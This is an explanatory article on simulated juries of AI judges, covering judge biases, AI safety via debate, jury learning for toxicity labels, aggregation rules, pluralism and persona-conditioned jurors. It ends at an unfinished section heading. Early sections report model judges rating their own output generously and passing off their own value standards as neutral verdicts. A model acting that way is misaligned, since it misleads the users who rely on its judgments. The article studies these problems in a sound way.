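# Juries of simulated viewpoints: combining persona-conditioned AI judges to decide contested questions

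## What a simulated jury is and what it is for

A simulated jury is a set of AI judges, each representing a person or a viewpoint. A stated rule combines their verdicts into one. People build such juries for questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether an online comment is harassment or whether an immigration policy is good. Each judge, or juror, may be a language model instructed to judge as a described person would, or a model fitted to one real person's past ratings. The jury's composition is which viewpoints have seats and how many each has.

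### Judges, debates and advisers

A language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to evaluate a piece of work against a standard. It can compare two answers and pick the better one (pairwise judging) or score each answer separately, often from 0 to 10 (pointwise judging). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with introducing the practice in 2023 to evaluate chatbots. People have since proposed using model judges for peer review, student grading, hiring and hate speech moderation (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026).

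These judges have a well-known tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality, to prefer whichever answer comes first (or last), and to rate their own output generously, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) recounts. Asking a judge the same question twice does not expose these biases, because a consistent judge may be consistently biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports high consistency on repeated tests alongside severe position bias.

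Debate is a way to help a judge decide a question that is too hard to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Later experiments often replace the human with a language model weaker than the debaters.

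Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer and the judge questions it before deciding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces this baseline to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In the 2026 paper's version, both protocols run for three rounds and use the same model as debater and adviser, so the main difference is whether anyone argues back.

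Most of this research uses questions with known answers, so that researchers can measure the judge's accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead tried debate on 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. They couldn't measure accuracy, so they counted how often each debater won. They also told the judge to stay objective, hoping to keep any assigned beliefs from affecting the result. That instruction removes an explicit persona, but it is much less clear that it removes a standpoint.

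### One judge, one standpoint

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that divide people. Where they had data on human answers, they mostly kept only questions on which no answer drew more than 70% of respondents. They tested the same models in different roles and counted neutral outcomes, which were "debatable" when a model answered the question itself and a tie when it judged two opposing answers or a debate. Models that were fairly neutral when answering took sides far more often when judging pairs of answers. When models judged debates, ties were also rarer than "debatable" answers had been on controversial questions, matters of taste and moral dilemmas, though the Llama models showed a few exceptions on other kinds of questions.

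The experiment is limited by its models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Llamas and a small Mistral), which are now old. Their neutrality when answering also depended partly on the prompt, which offered a neutral option; without it, GPT-4o often picked a side when answering too. Radharapu and colleagues also swapped in different debaters and concluded that judges keep their initial stance whoever argues. They plot the share of ties, which is direct evidence that judges remain as ready to take sides, but weaker evidence that they keep taking the same side.

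These judges were asked to pick a winner, so taking a side is not itself a fault. The problem is that they also chose a standard for deciding, and a user who sees only the verdict can't tell that they did. In moral dilemmas, they often reasoned from the number of lives saved. On citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent. Both standards are respectable, but many people reject each of them.

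Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "normative smuggling" when a model's value judgment replaces the user's and the result looks neutral. Their example is an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias, which relies on phrases like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Political traditions disagree about what those phrases mean, so any model that applies the rubric has to pick an interpretation. Tighter definitions help, but the model still has to classify borderline cases one way or the other.

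Adding more models does not automatically fix this. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political leanings in language models, averages the scores of three judges chosen from the right, left and centre of the models it examined. On its scale, a clearly left-leaning text scored 50.1 on average, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a supposedly balanced one 15.5. Either the judges' midpoint is off or the balanced text was not quite balanced, and there is no neutral way to tell which. The judges also agreed with one another very closely, which is reassuring for measuring how left-wing a text is but discouraging for anyone hoping that three different models would supply three different standpoints.

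### From seats to verdict

A simulated jury makes the jurors' viewpoints explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with a system that models individual annotators and lets a designer choose which of them serve on the jury. The process has five steps: allocate the seats, build the jurors, collect their ballots, apply an aggregation rule, and report the verdict with the dissent.

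One question in the benchmark by Radharapu and colleagues is whether DACA and the DREAM Act are good for America. DACA is a US programme that shields from deportation some people who came to the country illegally as children, and the DREAM Act is a proposed law that would give such people a path to permanent residence. One AI debater argues yes, another argues no, and the jury receives the transcript.

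Before the vote, the designer has to choose the jurors, and the transcript alone can't determine who they should be. The jury could match the adult population by party, or it could give extra weight to the people the policy affects most, such as the young immigrants or workers who believe they compete with them for jobs. Gordon and colleagues suggest something similar for a classifier of toxic comments, with a jury centred on women and Black jurors because they are common targets of harassment.

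A developer can then create each juror by prompting a language model to judge as a described person would, or by fitting a reward model, which learns from someone's past preferences to score answers numerically. Gordon and colleagues model individuals rather than groups, to avoid implying that any group holds a single opinion. All the jurors read the same debate. One may accept the yes side's evidence about tax revenue and still vote no, because the person it represents cares more about not rewarding a breach of immigration law. A juror might choose one answer, score or approve answers, or rank them if there are more than two. Choosing one answer doesn't record how strongly the juror leaned.

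The aggregation rule turns the ballots into a winner. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, write this step compactly. Each juror *i* is a function *jᵢ(x, y)* that gives a number to answer *y* for question *x*, and a welfare function *w* combines the numbers:

*w(x, y) = w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y))*

The function *w* might use the average of the jurors' scores or only the score of the least satisfied juror, and these can lead to different answers. Voting rules use rankings or choices instead, and different rules can also lead to different answers. A bridging score favours whichever side wins approval across groups that normally oppose each other.

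If the system then reports only that the yes side won, it has the same fault as a single judge and costs more to run. The report should also say which seats voted no and how easily the result could have changed. Gordon and colleagues' interface displays each juror's vote. Their method also estimates how many other juries of the same composition would have ruled differently, and finds the smallest change in composition that would reverse the decision.

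*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a more recent version, in which personalised reward models rank candidate answers and a voting rule selects one. Freedman argues that outsiders can inspect and adjust an explicit rule, whereas training one reward model on everyone's pooled feedback hides the aggregation inside the model. That seems right, but someone still has to choose the jury's members and the voting rule, and those choices can be unfair even when everyone can see them.

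### Averaging out mistakes, or representing people

People often confuse two different reasons for replacing one judge with several. One is to reduce error. If a question has a right answer and three judges each independently find it 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784), because two correct judges outvote one who is wrong. Adding more judges of the same quality raises the figure further, as long as their mistakes are independent.

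In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges on pairs of true and false statements they had written about ten scientific and technological developments. They gave some of the judges a false background belief. Each pair had a right answer, so it made sense to ask whether a larger panel, a discussion or extra weight for confident judges would correct individual judges' mistakes.

The other reason for using a jury is to represent different views. If 70% of a population favours a policy and 30% opposes it, and both sides understand it well, the 30% have not made a mistake. Adding jurors gives a better estimate of the split, but it doesn't settle whose values should count. Weighting jurors by accuracy no longer makes sense, because there is no correct answer to measure them against. Dropping a juror who keeps dissenting might improve a panel meant to reduce error, but in a representative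 panel it removes a view that the panel is supposed to include.

The minority votes in a 70–30 split are therefore noise to cancel if the jury is meant to average out mistakes, but if it is meant to represent a population, they show how many people would object and, when each vote is recorded with its seat, who those people are. Sorensen and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning chatbots, fits an average preference and so treats human variation as noise.

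How much variation disappears this way depends on the task. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of toxicity classifiers that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same classifiers scored 0.73 when the evaluation included the labels of people outside the majority.

People can disagree about which reading fits a particular split. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had a panel of judge models apply the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. The judges disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treated this as inconsistency and proposed refining the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see several defensible moral positions in the disagreement, and add that unanimity might have been worse because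 it would have hidden the choice between them.

The split alone cannot decide between them. Judge models also disagree for bad reasons, position bias among them, and a divergence between two pieces of software is not yet a divergence between two reasonable people. It helps to look at what the judges disagree about. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separate how a judge perceives two answers (which is clearer, which is more specific) from how much weight it gives each quality. For judge *j* they fit

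*Pr(j prefers A) ≈ σ(bⱼ + wⱼ · dⱼ)*

where *dⱼ* lists the judge's comparisons on 87 qualities, *wⱼ* the weights, *bⱼ* a constant lean towards A or B, and *σ* squeezes the total into a probability. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons. In one case 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and all 18 with a consistent view found the other more insightful. They differed over which quality mattered more.

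This is good evidence that much of the disagreement between judges concerns priorities. However, the 85.9% average excludes two judges with severe position bias, as well as comparisons in which a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Judges who disagreed overall also agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, well below that average, so some disagreements that appear to be about values are probably about facts.

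The DACA question surely involves disagreement about both facts and values. If jurors are divided because they hold different beliefs about how the policy affects wages, better evidence can resolve the disagreement, and outvoting the mistaken jurors is reasonable. If they agree on the effects but disagree about how much a parent's decision should count against a child, no evidence will bring them to agree. Yes-or-no ballots alone don't show which kind of disagreement divides the jury.

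### Which kind of pluralism one winner can serve

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three senses in which an AI system can be pluralistic, or respect many viewpoints, and each requires a different output.

A system is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a standard that is too loose creates a false balance between fringe claims and serious ones.

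Distributional pluralism means that a system gives each answer as often as the population it represents would. This requires choosing the population first, and the system will express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Steerable pluralism means that a user or developer can name a perspective and get answers that faithfully follow from it. The answers risk being caricatures if that perspective is as broad as a nationality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, and a juror fitted to a single person belongs in this category.

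A jury that returns one winner is best suited to steerable pluralism, because users can steer the verdict by changing the jurors. A known rule determines how the jurors' judgments produce that verdict.

A simulated jury that decides by majority can reflect a population's distribution of views in its membership, but not in its verdicts. If the jurors match the population exactly and 60% of that population prefers one answer, majority rule returns that answer every time, whereas a distributionally pluralistic system would return it 60% of the time. Drawing one juror at random for each verdict would restore the proportions, but chance would then decide each case. Radharapu and colleagues liken model judges to distributional pluralism, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the more decisive judges matched human answers less well.

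A developer also can't get the distribution of human views by asking one chatbot many times. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the tuning that makes them helpful assistants, and the tuned versions were mostly further from human survey answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason to build the different viewpoints deliberately.

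Overton pluralism is the sense of pluralism that a bare verdict fails outright, since Sorensen and colleagues define it in contrast to picking just one answer from the Overton window. A jury's verdict could still satisfy it if the winning answer already sets out the competing views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to write such answers, but if a jury chose one, the range of views would come from the answer's writer rather than the jury. Publishing the dissent beside the verdict also partly satisfies it, but only for viewpoints represented on the jury.

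## Jury learning: modelling each annotator and choosing the seats

### What a majority label hides

A developer who wants a program to detect toxic comments usually pays several people, called annotators, to label each comment, then trains the program on the majority's label. If three of five annotators call a comment harmless and two call it toxic, the training data records it as harmless and omits the dissent, even if the two dissenters were the only women who read it. Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to preserve these dissenting views.

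Keeping all five labels doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a model that must give one answer per comment makes the fewest errors by predicting the most common label. A model can instead predict a split, such as 40% toxic and 60% harmless, but the split alone doesn't show who would object. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all.

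This kind of jury is meant to represent people rather than average out their mistakes, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes it under "authority", as a way of settling who should decide. A simulated juror is therefore accurate if it gives the rating its real counterpart would have given, even if that rating is unreasonable.

### From past ratings to a verdict

Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments, with five annotators per comment. Each annotator rated at least 20 comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They also gave their gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important to them.

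Predicting how an annotator would rate a new comment is much like predicting how a subscriber will rate a film. Both draw on the person's own past ratings and those of similar people. A film service can usually also use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but a moderation system has to handle comments that nobody has rated yet, so its only information about a new comment is the text.

The jury learning model combines three kinds of embedding, which are learned lists of numbers. The content embedding represents the comment and comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, which Gordon and colleagues first adapted to toxicity using a separate dataset. The group embeddings represent the annotator's gender, race, politics and other characteristics. They pool the ratings of everyone in each group, which helps when an individual has rated only 20 comments. The annotator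 embedding captures how one person's ratings differ from those of their groups.

A Deep & Cross Network, a design borrowed from recommender systems, turns the three into one predicted rating. Its "cross" layers combine features explicitly, so the same wording can raise one annotator's predicted rating more than another's. Its "deep" layers are an ordinary neural network that can learn less regular combinations. Gordon and colleagues trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze BERTweet, because models like it soon start to memorise their training examples, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

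To use the system, a developer fills 12 seats, the usual number on an American jury. The description of a seat can be as loose as "Black" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The model predicts a rating from every annotator in the dataset, and the system then draws 100 juries at random that fit the descriptions. If *ŝᵢ(x)* is the predicted rating of comment *x* by annotator *i*, then jury *t* gives the comment the score

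*vₜ(x) = (1/12) Σ ŝᵢ(x)*, summed over the 12 members of jury *t*

and the verdict is the median of *v₁(x), …, v₁₀₀(x)*. A comment counts as toxic if that median is at least 1.

This procedure is called a median of means. It limits the effect of a few badly modelled annotators, because they distort only the juries they sit on. It offers much less protection when the model is wrong about a whole group, because the error affects every jury with seats for that group.

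The share of sampled juries that reached each verdict, for example 85% toxic and 15% not, measures how much the verdict depends on which members of each group were drawn, assuming their predicted ratings are right. If the model underestimates how offensive Black annotators find a phrase, all 100 juries could reach the same wrong verdict.

Averaging the ratings within each jury is also a choice. Suppose nine jurors rate a comment 0 and three rate it 4. The average is 1, which is high enough to count as toxic, but a majority vote would clear the comment by nine to three. Gordon and colleagues average numerical ratings and take a majority vote on yes-or-no labels, so a designer can reverse a verdict by switching from one format to the other, even with the same jurors.

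### How closely the jurors match real people

To test the model's predictions for individual jurors, Gordon and colleagues compared them with 24,545 real ratings of 5,000 comments excluded from training. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating, was 0.90 points for a standard classifier that also used BERTweet but made the same prediction for every annotator. The error was 0.81 for a version of the jury model that was given only the annotators' groups, and 0.61 for the full model.

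Demographic details such as race, gender, politics, education and age therefore removed 0.09 points of error, and adding the annotator's own record removed another 0.20, so the demographic details accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. A juror built from them alone would be close to a stereotype, giving the group's typical answer for a person who often wouldn't give it. Drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

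The standard classifier also predicted some groups' ratings much less accurately than others'. Its error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, whereas the full jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65. This smaller gap between groups is arguably a better argument for jury learning than the overall improvement. Still, the jury model's average error of 0.61 is large when "not toxic" and "slightly toxic" are only one point apart.

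A jury's average rating is easier to predict than one annotator's rating. Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments that had each been rated by ten annotators and treated each set of ten as a jury. They then compared each jury's predicted average with its actual average. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. Averaging cancels some of the individual errors. If the ten errors had been independent and had no shared bias, averaging would have reduced an individual error of 0.61 to about 0.19 (0.61/√10). The higher observed error of 0.27 suggests that the simulated jurors share some of their mistakes, although those 550 comments may also have been harder than most.

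### Moving the seats

In a conditional jury, a rule assigns some of the seats according to the content of the comment being judged. Gordon and colleagues sketch a program with six permanent jurors and six others, who are women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and Black jurors if it contains "#blm". The program checks for "#metoo" first and stops if it finds it, so a tweet with both hashtags would get six women and no seats reserved for Black jurors. The program is only an illustration, and grouping comments by topic would be less crude, but with any such rule someone still has to decide which people a comment concerns.

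The smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict produces what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury. Suppose group *k* has *pₖ* of the 12 seats and a predicted score of *sₖ*, and there are *m* groups. The jury's score is

*v = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ) / 12*

and the comment is toxic if *v* is above 1. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into a toxic one with as little change as possible, the system looks for new seat numbers *qₖ* that

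*minimise (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₘ − qₘ)²*

while the new seats still add up to 12, none is negative, and the new score is above 1. This is called a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares. Squaring makes large changes to any one group expensive, so taking a seat from each of two groups costs less than taking two seats from one of them.

If two groups have scores of 0.6 and 1.6, a jury with eight seats for the first group and four for the second scores (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6)/12 = 0.93, and the comment stays up. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the score to (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.6)/12 = 1.02, which changes the verdict to toxic. If the second group's score were 1.3 instead, the original jury would score 0.83, and three seats would have to move to change the verdict.

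This calculation gives each group a single score, which brings back some of the averaging that modelling individual jurors was meant to avoid. Suppose that predicted ratings within each group vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Then roughly 41% of randomly drawn eight-to-four juries would call the comment toxic, compared with about 52% of seven-to-five juries. The verdict reverses, but both shares are close to half. A report that gives the counterfactual jury should therefore also give the share of juries that agree with the verdict.

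### What moderators did with the seats

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 Discord and Reddit moderators and asked each to design a jury for an imaginary platform. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled 12 seats by choosing a race, gender and political affiliation for each juror. The analysis covers 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found among the original annotators. The original annotators were 74% White, so the moderators' juries were about three-quarters non-White. Thirteen moderators explained their choices by citing diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

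The form probably influenced these results. It offered seven options for race and four for gender, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly over the options would have given White jurors one seat in seven and non-binary jurors one in four. Those shares would have come from the menu at least as much as from any view about who ought to judge. (Principles for allocating seats are a separate problem.)

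The moderators' juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. The comments whose verdict changed were more contested. Pairs of annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The 13.6% may reflect more than the choice of jury, because the comparison also changed the model. The moderators' verdicts came from the jury model, while the original verdicts came from a standard classifier, whose predictions differ anyway. A fair comparison would have used the same jury model with a jury that matched the dataset's own mix of annotators. Without it, we can't tell how many of the changes came from the choice of jurors. A changed decision also counts as an improvement only if one already accepts that the new jury has the better claim to decide.

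There is better evidence that the model represented the chosen jurors. Gordon and colleagues drew jurors to fit the moderators' compositions and compared the model's predictions with the ratings those people had actually given. The average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. But they had to drop about 4% of the seat descriptions because too few people in the dataset matched them. Their breakdown of errors by group also leaves out non-binary annotators, whose share of the seats the moderators had increased most.

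### What later annotator models confirm and correct

Gordon and colleagues' design remains fairly competitive with newer models. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares it with a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the task among specialised sub-networks. The newer model predicted ratings of conversational safety clearly better and trained about twice as fast, but the two did about equally well on toxicity and politeness.

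Other researchers have replaced the custom network with a general language model. Any jury for debates would need to do the same, since Gordon and colleagues limited their text model to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. The change also let researchers test the annotator's identity alone, which Gordon and colleagues had not done in their 2022 study. They had only compared group information with and without the annotator's identity.

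In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions were given only the text to be rated. Others were also given the annotator's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID number, or both. For new texts rated by annotators in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID alone.

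Orlikowski and colleagues then tested the models on annotators absent from the training data. As expected, the ID was useless there, but the demographic details barely helped either. To find out why those details had helped before, they separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. Nearly all the benefit was for annotators with unique combinations. The model had apparently learned individual annotators' habits and was using the descriptions to identify them, much as it would use an ID.

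The same thing could have happened in jury learning. Gordon and colleagues also tested on familiar annotators, and their group-only model used even more attributes, enough to single out many individuals. Some of the 0.09 points they credited to group information may therefore have come from information about individuals, which would make the case against demographic stereotypes stronger than they claimed. It also adds to a privacy concern they raise, because a combination of ordinary attributes can identify an unnamed juror.

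Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion using a subset of the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used. They argue that rich combinations of demographic attributes predict a good deal, even though single attributes predict little. Their best demographic model scored 0.645 on F1, a measure that balances missed toxic ratings against false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. A model with a separate output for each annotator and no demographics scored 0.543.

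That comparison is weaker than it looks. As Zhang and Çöltekin point out, most annotators had supplied only about 20 ratings, too few to train a separate output for each person. When they switched to a different text encoder, a plain model with no information about annotators scored 0.613, and the demographic model's advantage shrank to about 0.03. They also split the data by text, not by person. Their counts imply that at least 1,765 of the 2,656 annotators in the test set also appeared in training, so the model could have been recognising individuals here too. Only 86 toxicity ratings in the test set came from non-binary annotators, and Zhang and Çöltekin warn against relying on results for groups that small.

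In *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of toxicity ratings, the only annotator characteristics that mattered in every division of the data were whether the person was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These attitudes are nearly the same as the toxicity judgment itself, so a developer can't use them instead of demographics to fill seats before knowing what the jurors think of the comment.

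Showing a language model how a person has judged before does help it predict that person's judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict individual annotators' judgments of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. The two top-ranked systems put examples of an annotator's past labels into the prompt. For the winner, those examples produced large gains, while demographics made a negligible difference. The three leading teams also predicted individuals' judgments first and then combined them, as a jury does, to estimate how opinion would split. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used only ten examples per annotator.

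The competition also showed that predicting individual annotators is still hard. On the irony data, which covered 506 annotators and nine languages, only the winner predicted individuals' labels significantly better than a rule that always gives the most common label. Its error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the rule. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in training, so Leonardelli and colleagues could not say how well the systems would predict the labels of new people.

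Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues tested that in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). They trained Gemma 2 9B, another small model, on half of the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. For each new rater, the model received demographic details, some of the person's past ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that a second language model had inferred from those ratings. Past ratings helped most on all four of the larger datasets, which included part of the toxicity data from the jury learning study. The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Raters can also read and correct their profiles, unlike embeddings.

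A jury can seat people who weren't in the original data, provided each of them first supplies some ratings. One or two ratings may not be enough to tell people apart. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a program that tried to identify annotators from their labels and explanations did far better when it had several annotations by the same person at once. Even a jury built from good profiles gives only rough predictions. When Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues simulated 100 raters to predict which items real people would agree about, the simulation explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement. The true level of agreement was itself uncertain, though, because each item had only about five real raters.

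Demographic details did predict answers well in one of their datasets, a survey of Americans' opinions, because of political affiliation. Labelling jury seats by party is therefore probably more informative for a question about DACA than for one about toxic comments. If a group's average view is close to everyone else's, giving it more seats will rarely change the verdict, even if its members disagree widely with one another. This doesn't count against reserving seats for the people most often targeted by harassment if the reason is that they are entitled to a say.

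Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also sorted raters by value profile rather than by demographic group. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, dividing raters into two clusters preserved 60% of the useful information about individuals. The clusters were roughly those who tolerate offensive language and those who react strongly to it. With finer clusters on the same data, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across the clusters. Allocating jury seats by value profile would change verdicts far more than allocating them by race or gender, but it would also let a developer nearly decide the verdict by choosing how many easily offended jurors to appoint.

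## Jurors made by prompting: how faithful they are

A developer who wants a jury for the DACA debate probably has no past ratings to fit the jurors to, because very few people have rated a transcript of an AI debate. The developer can instead describe each juror in the prompt (persona conditioning), which needs no training and works for any question. But the juror's judgments then depend on what the model has learned about people of that description, which may be wrong.

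### Ways to describe a juror

The shortest description of a juror is a demographic profile. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) puts a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" before the question, and sometimes adds a second attribute such as age or education.

A developer can also state the juror's beliefs, for example that a country should enforce its immigration laws as written. Beliefs usually predict judgments better than demographics do, but on a contested question they can nearly determine the vote. A juror prompted to believe that illegal entry should never lead to residence will reject the DREAM Act whatever the debaters argue, so the developer has in effect decided that juror's vote.

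A biography gives the model more detail. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write biographies from real people's survey answers, film reviews or shopping records. One describes a 33-year-old Black man in the Northeast who works in school administration, attends religious services weekly and leans Democratic without being strongly liberal. When Claude also received the person's demographic details, it tended to open with a list of them and write less about how the person behaved.

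Some personas come with evidence of what they think, usually questions and answers that the juror has to stay consistent with. The answers can come from a real person, but Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used synthetic personas with synthetic answers for their panel in *Beyond a Single Judge*.

It is also possible to induce a persona without describing it in the juror's prompt, by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The developer first runs the model on many prompts that contain the persona and on matching prompts that don't, and records the activations *h* at one layer. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with the persona:

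*v = average h with the persona − average h without it*

While the model judges, the developer adds a multiple of this direction at the same layer:

*h′ = h + αv*

The developer can adjust the persona's strength smoothly by changing *α*, which is hard to do with words. However, the procedure doesn't show which *α* corresponds to a real person. If the model has a stereotyped idea of a group, *v* will probably carry the stereotype too. Occhipinti, Lee, Wu and their colleagues all used prompts, so their results don't directly apply to jurors steered this way.

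### Which groups a profile helps

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether a profile makes a judge's ratings more like those of the group it names. They used 43,402 ratings in which 971 people scored how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, or how polite a work email was. The ratings came from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues had used to train their annotator models. As judges, 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rated the same texts on the same five-point scale, with and without a profile. Eleven were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other twelve had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

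For each text, Occhipinti and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five ratings. They compared this distribution, *p*, with the distribution *q* of the group's real ratings:

*s = 1 − EMD(p, q) / 4*

Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The effect of a profile, *Δs*, is the score with the profile minus the score without it, so a negative *Δs* means that the profile made the judge match the people it was supposed to represent less closely.

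One Reddit comment complains, with some swearing, about old men in politics telling women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive. Given a woman's profile, Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67. Without a profile, it leaned towards calling the comment offensive and scored about 0.64 by the same formula. By this measure the profile helped slightly, even though a juror built this way would almost never rate the comment very offensive, as one of the four women did.

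Without a profile, the instruction-tuned judges generally matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than those with less or more education. Adding a profile improved ten of the eleven base models but only five of the twelve instruction-tuned models, and the average effect across those twelve was close to zero.

That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. In instruction-tuned models, the profiles for White people, men, college graduates and people with a high-school education moved the judge closer to the group. The profiles for Asian people, women, people with graduate degrees and Black people moved it further away, with the largest loss for Black annotators (*Δs* = −0.033). Most of the loss was on offensiveness, where it was 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 each for women and Asian annotators, and 0.087 for Black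 women. A loss of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction.

The results only roughly support Occhipinti and colleagues' conclusion that profiles help majority groups and hurt minority groups. The high-school profile helped, the graduate-degree profile hurt, and no minority profile did any harm on politeness. The gain for college graduates also disappeared when the researchers checked only whether the model's top choice matched the group's.

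The ratings themselves give a better idea of what went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is how far each group's real offensiveness ratings were from the overall human average, and how far the group's profile moved the instruction-tuned judges:

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
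| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The Black profile shifted the judges' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. Women rated offensiveness almost the same as everyone else, but the woman's profile raised the judges' ratings. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but their profile raised the judges' ratings.

A profile could also shift a judge's ratings in the right direction without bringing them closer to the group's, because the judge's starting point could be wrong. When a profile raised an instruction-tuned judge's offensiveness ratings, they generally moved further from the human ratings, and larger increases made the match worse (a correlation of −0.93).

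Changing the wording of the prompt or using a larger model doesn't seem to fix the problem. When the model stated its own identity in a short interview instead of receiving a profile, the effect became negative for all sixteen groups. Larger models generally matched human ratings better (a correlation of 0.85 between size and score), but they responded no better to profiles (a correlation of 0.016). However, the tests stopped at 70 billion parameters, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. A much stronger model, or one given more than two attributes, might do better.

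Some evidence from opinion surveys is more favourable. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. However, the system had trained on questions from the same families, and an answer that didn't change between groups counted as half right. Direction is also the easiest part to predict, since a system that exaggerates a group's views can still get it right.

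### A group's average is easier to estimate than a person

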